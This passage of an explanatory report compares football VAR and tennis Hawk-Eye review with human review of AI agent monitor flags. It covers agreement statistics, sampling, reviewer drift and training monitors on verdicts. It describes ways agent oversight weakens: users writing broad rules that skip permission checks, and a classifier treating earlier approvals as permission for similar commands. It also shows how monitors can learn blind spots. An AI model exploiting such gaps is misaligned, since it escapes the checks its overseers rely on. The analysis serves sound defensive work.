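The company also has to report the two results separately. The Premier League states that officials got 84% of the 56 incidents right on the field and 96% after VAR. The second figure includes the three errors that were not clear and obvious, so only 51 of the incidents, or 91%, ended with the decision the panel preferred. The Scottish FA avoids this ambiguity by having its panel vote separately on the original call, the VAR's intervention and the final decision. It also grades each incident's difficulty, so nobody has to compare officials without knowing how hard their decisions were.

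The panel's results over a full season also suggest that VARs err mostly by failing to intervene. The panel found 25 VAR errors in 2025/26, seven more than the season before, according to Sports Illustrated's *2025–26 Premier League Table Without Every Official VAR Error*. The news site Adomonline reports that only three were wrong interventions, so the other 22 were presumably failures to intervene. Football may accept that imbalance as a result of its high threshold, but a company with the example's costs should not.

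### Measuring agreement beyond chance

When reviewers allow nearly everything, they agree most of the time even if they never block the same actions. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each reviewer blocked at their usual rate but chose the actions at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

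Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each block 2% of flags and agree on 97%. Of 1,000 flags, they would decide as follows:

| | Second reviewer blocks | Second reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer blocks | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| First reviewer allows | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

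By chance, both would block 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of flags and both would allow 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, giving a chance agreement of 96.08%. Kappa is therefore

(0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

The two reviewers agreed on 97% of actions, but each blocked only a quarter of the actions that the other blocked. Comparing their block rates would not have revealed this disagreement, because the rates are identical.

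The Key Match Incidents Panel has slightly lower raw agreement but a much higher kappa. In the first two rounds, two members picked at random would have agreed about 95% of the time on whether the original call was right. Because members judged about 16% of calls wrong, they would agree only about 74% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for more than two judges is 0.82. This probably overstates how well members would agree if they judged independently, since they discuss each incident before they vote.

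### When agreement and accuracy come apart

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are bad. The earlier cost calculations assumed reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. If two such reviewers make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 90% of flags, but their kappa is only 0.19. It is this low because most of the actions they block are harmless, and they rarely block the same harmless actions.

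Reviewers can also agree on every flag and still do worse. The table compares these two reviewers with two hypothetical pairs, using the example's 817 flags a day and its costs of $1,000 for each missed harmful action and $20 for each wrong block.

| Reviewers | Agreement | Kappa | Daily cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80%, wrongly block 5%, and err independently | 90% | 0.19 | about $4,200 |
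| Catch 50%, wrongly block 2%, and always give the same verdict | 100% | 1 | about $8,800 |
| Allow everything | 100% | undefined | $17,000 |

The middle pair might have learned the same bad rule, such as treating any approval earlier in a session as permission for similar commands. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier made this mistake, and reviewers could teach it to one another in training. In the last row, both reviewers allow every action, so chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

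A company should therefore check accuracy first, using planted cases and careful investigations of past flags. Kappa is most useful for finding out why accuracy is low. If kappa is also low, reviewers may be interpreting the standard differently or may lack the evidence to apply it. If kappa is high, reviewers probably share a mistake, and more training in the same standard would reinforce that mistake.

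Agreement between reviewers is also useful in itself. A user who knows that reviewers always block deletions on shared servers can ask an administrator first. But this benefit is unlikely to justify missing thousands of dollars' worth of harm a day.

### Written precedents and calibration meetings

A phrase such as "clearly unauthorised" means little to reviewers until they have seen examples of actions that qualify and actions that don't. UEFA gives referees such examples in a library of explained video clips. In a similar library for AI agents, each precedent could contain the user's messages, the agent's command, the verdict, and the fact that would have changed the verdict. In one precedent, reviewers might have allowed an agent to delete a folder because the agent had created it in the same session. The next could be a nearly identical deletion that reviewers blocked because the folder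 had existed before the session began.

The panel's published comments are more useful to referees when they give the facts behind a decision. In several, the panel says only that contact was "below the threshold" for a penalty, so referees can't tell where the threshold lies. In its comment on a possible handball by Manchester United's Harry Maguire, the panel explains that his arms were within the line of his body, the contact was accidental and he did not score the goal himself, all of which a referee can look for in the next incident.

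Reviewers should also meet regularly to judge the same cases. The Premier League's panel discusses each incident before voting, which may lead members to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest status. The judges in the judo experiment conformed in this way when they knew the referee's score. A company can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to record a verdict and a reason privately, then discuss the case and vote again. It should calculate kappa only from the first votes, because they measure how well reviewers agree on their own. The second votes show whether the discussion resolved any disagreements.

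These meetings should include some cases that reviewers found easy. Otherwise, they may conclude that nearly every decision is debatable and become less willing to block anything.

### Double review and a panel for splits

To measure agreement in ordinary work, the company can send a random 5% of flags to a second reviewer. In the example deployment, that is about 41 flags a day, and reviewing them again takes about two hours and costs about $200. The second reviewer must not see the first verdict, and neither reviewer should know which flags are in the sample.

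Such a sample would take about 25 days to reach 1,000 flags like those in the kappa example, and both reviewers would have blocked the action in only five of them. The true kappa could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.4. The company could learn faster by also double-reviewing flags that the monitor gives a high probability of harm, since reviewers block those more often. It should calculate those results separately because they don't represent the whole queue.

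When two reviewers disagree, somebody has to decide what happens to the action in the meantime. For the example's reviewers, the verdicts imply these chances of harm, if their mistakes are independent:

| Verdicts | Chance that the action is harmful |
|---|---|
| Both allow | about 0.1% |
| One allows, one blocks | about 7% |
| Both block | about 84% |

Under the example's assumptions, blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. When reviewers disagree, the action should therefore stay blocked, even though the reviewer who wanted to allow it is usually right.

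A panel can then settle the case. If reviewers agree 90% of the time, the 41 double-reviewed flags would produce about four disagreements a day. Three panel members spending five minutes on each would need about an hour in total, which would cost about $100. The Premier League's panel includes former players. This one should likewise include someone who uses agents in daily work, because security staff alone may not know what developers normally expect an agent to do. The panel's decision and reasons can go straight into the library of precedents.

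A second reviewer can also prevent harm directly. If either of two independent reviewers can block an action, together they catch 96% of harmful actions, compared with 80% for one reviewer, but they wrongly block almost 10% of harmless ones. For a flag with the average 2% chance of harm and a wrong block costing $20, a second review is worth paying for if the possible loss is above about $1,800. Above about $9,200, blocking without review is cheaper still. Reviewers who share training and habits will tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller. Pairing people from different teams might preserve more of it.

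### Sampling actions that nobody flagged

Reviewing flags twice can't reveal what the monitor misses. The Key Match Incidents Panel also examines cases in which VAR didn't step in, which is how it could find the missed penalty at Aston Villa. In the first two rounds, VAR changed the decision in only four of the 56 incidents. But the panel sees only the incidents that the league and Pro Ref list. In Liverpool's match against Arsenal, as Critchlow (2026) reports in *KMI Panel rule on Isak-Timber penalty & Madueke red*, the panel was not shown a first-minute challenge by Liverpool's Trey Nyoni that former referees thought could have earned a red card, so nobody knows how its members would have voted on it.

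A random sample avoids that kind of selection, but it is a poor way to measure rare misses. If reviewers check *n* actions at random and find none harmful, they can be about 95% confident that the share of harmful actions is below 3/*n*. If they check 40 unflagged actions a day for 30 days and find none harmful, the share could still be as high as 0.25%, or about 500 missed harmful actions a day. To rule out more than 20 a day, they would have to check about 30,000 actions, which would take 1,500 hours.

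The company can improve its chances of finding misses by sampling more heavily where they are likely. With auto mode's error rates, the fast filter would stop about 16,200 actions a day that the reasoning check would then clear. About two of these would be harmful, or about one in 8,000, which is about eight times the rate among unflagged actions in general. That is still rare, so the company should narrow the group further, for example to irreversible actions on customer data.

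A small random sample of actions is still useful for finding whole categories that the monitor handles badly. Reviewers might notice that the monitor never flags anything from a newly installed tool, or that it receives only the first part of long scripts. The company should sample from every tool, including those that agents rarely use. If the company adds the sampled actions to the ordinary review queue without labels, reviewers can no longer assume that the monitor flagged everything they see.

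## How people and systems change once they can be overruled

A review system can change the decisions it is meant to check. An umpire who knows that video review may expose a bad call has a reason to call differently, and a user whose AI agent keeps asking for permission has a reason to turn those requests off. A company may therefore misjudge the value of review if it bases its estimate on decisions people made before review was introduced.

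### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye review

Professional tennis players could first challenge line calls in March 2006, but Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, the newest version of a study by Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), uses those records to compare umpires in 109 matches without review and 589 with it. The records don't include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them from where each ball landed, who won the point and which challenges succeeded. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the umpire must have called it in.

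Once players could challenge calls, umpires called more of the closest balls in. Among balls landing within 20 mm of the line, on either side, the share called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. Umpires had wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed just outside, and this error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third. The rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed just inside fell by 4.1 points.

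The effect on overall accuracy is less certain. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that umpires made 8% fewer mistakes. The 2026 version has a similar estimate for balls within 100 mm of the line, a 1.1 percentage point drop in the mistake rate, but it is not statistically significant. The average also combines serves and other shots, for which the effects differed.

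| Change in the share of wrong calls | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 mm of the line | up 7.3 points | down 3.1 points (not significant) |
| 20 to 100 mm from the line | down 1.7 points | down 2.0 points |
| All balls within 100 mm | no change | down 2.3 points (borderline) |

Serves average 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h. Umpires who started watching more carefully could perhaps see the slower shots better, but on the closest serves they could do little more than change which way they guessed.

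Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appear in both periods, the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was much smaller. A senior official from the time told them that umpires had not been told to call more balls in.

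### Why a wrong "out" is worse for the umpire

When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point because the ball was out. An "out" call stops the rally, and the players can't resume it from the same position. If Hawk-Eye overturns that call, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. An umpire who is unsure can avoid having to make that decision by calling the ball in.

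Umpires' calls within matches fit this explanation. After a reversal, umpires shifted their later close calls away from the mistake Hawk-Eye had exposed. The shift after each additional reversed "out" call was 8.9 points larger than after a reversed "in" call. This comparison is only suggestive, because players choose which calls to challenge.

Umpires may also have learned from the replays that they had been calling too many close balls out. But correcting that bias alone should have reduced mistakes near the line, and the estimates show that wrong "in" calls rose by about twice as much as wrong "out" calls fell.

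An earlier version of the study tried to measure umpires' reluctance with a model of attention. In the model, watching closely takes effort, so umpires choose how closely to watch and then make the call they expect to be less bad for them. Being overruled adds a psychological penalty. Based on the change in the two kinds of mistake, the study estimated that umpires came to care 37% more about wrong "out" calls. That figure depends on umpires trading off effort and mistakes in this way, and on review being the only reason their calls changed. The main text of the 2026 version omits both the model and the estimate. The evidence that umpires' calls changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they changed.

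Baseball umpires also reacted to being overruled. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* found that after players won a challenge, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone where they had been wrong, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. Over the 2026 season, the zone that umpires called moved closer to the automated one than earlier trends would suggest. Major League Baseball had also redefined the zone that year, so umpires may have been following the new definition.

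### When fewer mistakes are worth less

A tournament could estimate the value of review by taking the number of mistakes umpires made before review was introduced and subtracting those that challenges would correct. Almog and colleagues compare that estimate with what happened, in mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
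| With review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Share of mistakes that challenges corrected | 33.8% | 21.6% | |
| Left after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Left if umpires had called as before | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |

Review removed 4.87 mistakes per 100 balls, about a quarter of them because umpires changed their calls. That change added 0.39 wrong "in" calls and removed 1.57 wrong "out" calls per 100 balls. The simple estimate therefore understates the value of review if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but overstates it if a wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" (1.57 / 0.39).

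The change in umpires' calls once they can be overruled can decide whether a review system is worth buying. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. Suppose that a wrong "in" does ten times as much harm as a wrong "out" and that corrections cost nothing. On an estimate that ignores the change in umpires' calls, Hawk-Eye is worth that price if each wrong "out" costs at least $386. Including the change raises the figure to $435. A tournament that put the cost at $400 would therefore buy the system only if it ignored the change.

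In the example deployment, a missed harmful action does 50 times as much harm as a wrong block. If a company starts auditing its reviewers and they respond by blocking less, total mistakes could fall sharply while total harm rises, because each additional missed action cancels the benefit of avoiding 50 wrong blocks.

### Football referees after a VAR intervention

Referees in Israel's top division showed yellow cards twice as often after a VAR intervention as before it. In *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions*, Samuel, Galily and colleagues examined 94 penalty incidents that sent the referee to the screen. Yellow cards rose from 0.04 to 0.08 per minute, while fouls fell slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20. The researchers suggest that referees use cards, which the VAR generally can't review, to regain control of the match.

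Referees also show more cards as a match goes on, whether or not the VAR intervenes, and the study had no comparison matches. However, it cites card counts from 1,836 German matches, which allow a rough correction. In those matches, the card rate was about 32% higher after half-time than before it, and about 57% higher after the 30th minute than in the first half-hour. This normal increase could explain a good part of the doubling, but probably not all of it. A disputed penalty may also make players angrier or force the losing team to take more risks.

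*When technology meets judgment* compares the Premier League before and after VAR with the Championship, the division below, which had no VAR in either season. Relative to the Championship, the Premier League gained 0.07 penalties, 0.07 red cards and 0.37 yellow cards per match. The next table shows how far the Premier League was above or below the Championship in each season, based on the study's averages.

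| Premier League minus Championship, per match | Yellow cards | Red cards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17, no VAR | +0.11 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2017/18, no VAR | −0.45 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| 2018/19, no VAR | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2023/24, VAR in the Premier League | +0.14 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

Yellow cards are the best test of whether referees changed their behaviour, because the VAR can directly add penalties and red cards but not yellow cards. But the gap in yellow cards changed by 0.56 between the first two seasons, before either league had VAR, so a change of 0.37 could easily have another cause. The study calls this result exploratory.

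The gap in penalties was steadier, but the Premier League's rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.28 per match, and most of the difference comes from a fall in the Championship. The study reports a standard error of only 0.007 for this estimate. If penalties occur roughly at random, the standard error should be nearer 0.05, and a change of 0.07 could be due to chance.

### Whether officials leave hard calls to the video

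Many fans suspect that officials take less care when video review can correct them. Darden Ideas to Action, a publication of the University of Virginia's business school, describes a survey in which fans believed that VAR leads referees to take more risks and make more mistakes.

In the best test in football, the effects of feedback depended on the referee's experience. *The Effects of Real-Time Feedback on Effort and Performance* (Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, 2025) found some evidence that experienced referees put in less effort once they received feedback during matches. Their first decisions were no worse, and their final decisions improved because they could correct mistakes. Inexperienced referees put in more effort but made worse first decisions, and the corrections only brought them back to their earlier standard. Neither group fits the popular complaint that referees who rely on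 video try less and so make worse decisions.

Referees describe both benefits and drawbacks of VAR. *The effects of VAR interventions on self-rated mental fatigue and self-rated performance* (Samuel, Englert and colleagues, 2024) reviews interviews in which Turkish referees said that VAR lets them decide with more confidence and less anxiety. But a correction usually brings a low mark for the match and can lose a referee later appointments, and several Israeli referees wanted to get through matches without being corrected. In the study's own data, nine referees reported more mental fatigue after the nine matches with a VAR intervention than after the 35 without, though those nine matches may just have been harder to referee.

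In tennis, Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires became less accurate overall, but the extra "in" calls could be a way of leaving hard decisions to someone else. When an umpire calls a doubtful ball in, play continues and the players can decide whether to challenge. Umpires could already pass on some responsibility this way on clay before Hawk-Eye, because the ball leaves a mark that the receiving player could see and ask to have inspected. Officials may watch just as carefully and still prefer the call that is easier to correct.

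That preference is sensible if somebody does correct the call. In tennis, challenges corrected only about a third of the wrong "in" calls. A company that tells reviewers "if in doubt, let it run, because the audit will catch it" should first check how many mistakes the audit catches.

### Reviewers and the mistakes nobody reports

People who review AI agents may gradually become too permissive, because blocking a harmless action draws complaints, while harm they miss may never be noticed. This is an inference from how umpires behaved, and nobody appears to have measured it in people who review agents.

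Suppose a reviewer considers being blamed for missed harm *k* times as bad as a complaint about a wrong block. Only a share *v* of missed harm is ever traced back to the reviewer, but every wrong block draws a complaint. With *p* as the chance that the action is harmful, a reviewer who simply wants to avoid trouble blocks it when

*pvk* > 1 − *p*

which is the same as

*p* > 1 / (1 + *vk*)

If *k* is 50 and all missed harm is discovered, the reviewer blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of harm, which is also the best threshold for the example company. If only a tenth of missed harm is discovered, the reviewer's threshold rises to 17%. The reviewer would then allow an action with a 10% chance of harm. Allowing it would cost the company an expected $100, compared with $18 for blocking it.

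A reviewer with these incentives and the same ability as the reviewers in the signal detection example would catch 76% of harmful actions instead of 93%. Mistakes would cost the company about $4,200 a day, up from $2,300. But wrong blocks would fall from 56 a day to 10. Complaints would fall too, so a manager who judged the team by complaints would think it had improved.

Reviewers could also drift the other way, towards blocking more. If one missed disaster could end a reviewer's career, *k* might be 1,000, and the reviewer would block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, even if only a tenth of missed harm came to light. Tennis doesn't settle which way reviewers would drift, because umpires moved towards the kind of mistake that challenges corrected more often. They seem to have been avoiding awkward corrections rather than hiding mistakes. For a reviewer of agents, though, both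 motives favour allowing the action, which avoids an immediate argument and makes a mistake less likely to come to light.

### Users who write rules to stop the prompts

Anthropic has measured the change in users' behaviour. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as permission to run anything through Python. If both figures are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

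Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures don't show why. Some users will have been working in a disposable test environment, where broad permission is reasonable. But Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because fatigue from the prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

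Rules like these can make a monitoring system look better while it misses more harmful actions. Suppose they let 30% of the example company's actions skip the monitor, and harmful actions are equally common among the skipped and checked actions. Six of the 20 harmful actions a day would go unchecked, and the monitor would miss about two of the 14 it checked. The true miss rate would rise from 17% to about 42%. But flags would fall from 817 to about 572 a day, precision would stay at 2%, and reviewers would have more time for each flag.

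Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company could instead make broad rules expire after a day or when a task ends. It should also count the actions that no monitor reads and report that number next to the number of flags. If the number of unread actions keeps rising, the prompts are probably too demanding.

### Monitors that learn from reviewers' verdicts

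Companies can use reviewers' verdicts to train the next version of a monitor. The verdicts are plentiful and easy to collect, but the monitor then learns to predict what reviewers would say rather than what is harmful. If reviewers tend to err in one direction, the monitor will learn to do the same. This too is an inference, and nobody seems to have published measurements of this effect in agent monitors.

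When a monitor is trained on reviewers' verdicts, their random mistakes matter less than the ones they share. If reviewers occasionally clear a dangerous deletion because they are tired, most similar deletions in the training data will still have the right label. But if they always clear a deletion when the user approved a similar one earlier in the session, the monitor will learn to stop flagging such deletions. Reviewers will then no longer see them, so they won't produce the verdicts that could correct the monitor.

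Reviewers mostly see flagged actions, so their verdicts can train the monitor to stop flagging some actions but give it few examples of harm it has missed. Over several rounds of training, the queue would shrink and precision would probably rise, but the monitor would come to miss whole categories of harm.

When a reviewer blocks a command, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage, so a wrong block that the user doesn't contest goes into the training data labeled as a confirmed case of harm. Almog and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge detained would have returned to court.

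### Detecting a change in reviewers or monitors

A company should track each reviewer's missed harms and wrong blocks separately over time. Planted cases can measure both, but if all of them are dangerous, a reviewer who blocks everything gets a perfect score. The company should therefore also plant harmless cases, especially ones that look alarming.

The most informative cases are close to the line, as they were in tennis. The company could prepare pairs of cases that differ in one fact, so that the user's instructions barely cover the action in one case and narrowly fail to cover it in the other. This table uses invented figures to show what a shift would look like.

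| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Actions just outside the instructions that reviewers block | 70% | 55% |
| Actions just inside the instructions that reviewers block | 30% | 15% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 70% | 70% |

Overall accuracy hasn't changed, but reviewers now let through 45% of the unauthorised actions instead of 30%. If they had become careless, they would also have done worse on the authorised actions. Ten cases of each kind a day would be enough to detect a change this large from one month to the next.

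The company can run a similar comparison around the monitor's threshold by sending reviewers some actions that scored just below it, and so weren't flagged, without telling them which these are. If reviewers block these about as often as actions that scored just above the threshold, some of the actions below it probably deserve a flag. The verdicts also provide examples for the monitor that it would otherwise lack.

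Before training a new monitor, the company should set aside some test cases that neither version has learned from. It can't rely on reviewers' verdicts alone as the correct answers, because a monitor that had learned the reviewers' bias would score well. It can use planted cases and a small random sample of real flags that someone has investigated properly. If each investigation takes half an hour, investigating 2% of the example company's flags would take about eight hours of work a day and find a harmful action roughly every three days. If the new monitor misses harmful actions in this set that the old one caught, the company should check how reviewers had judged similar cases before deploying the new version.
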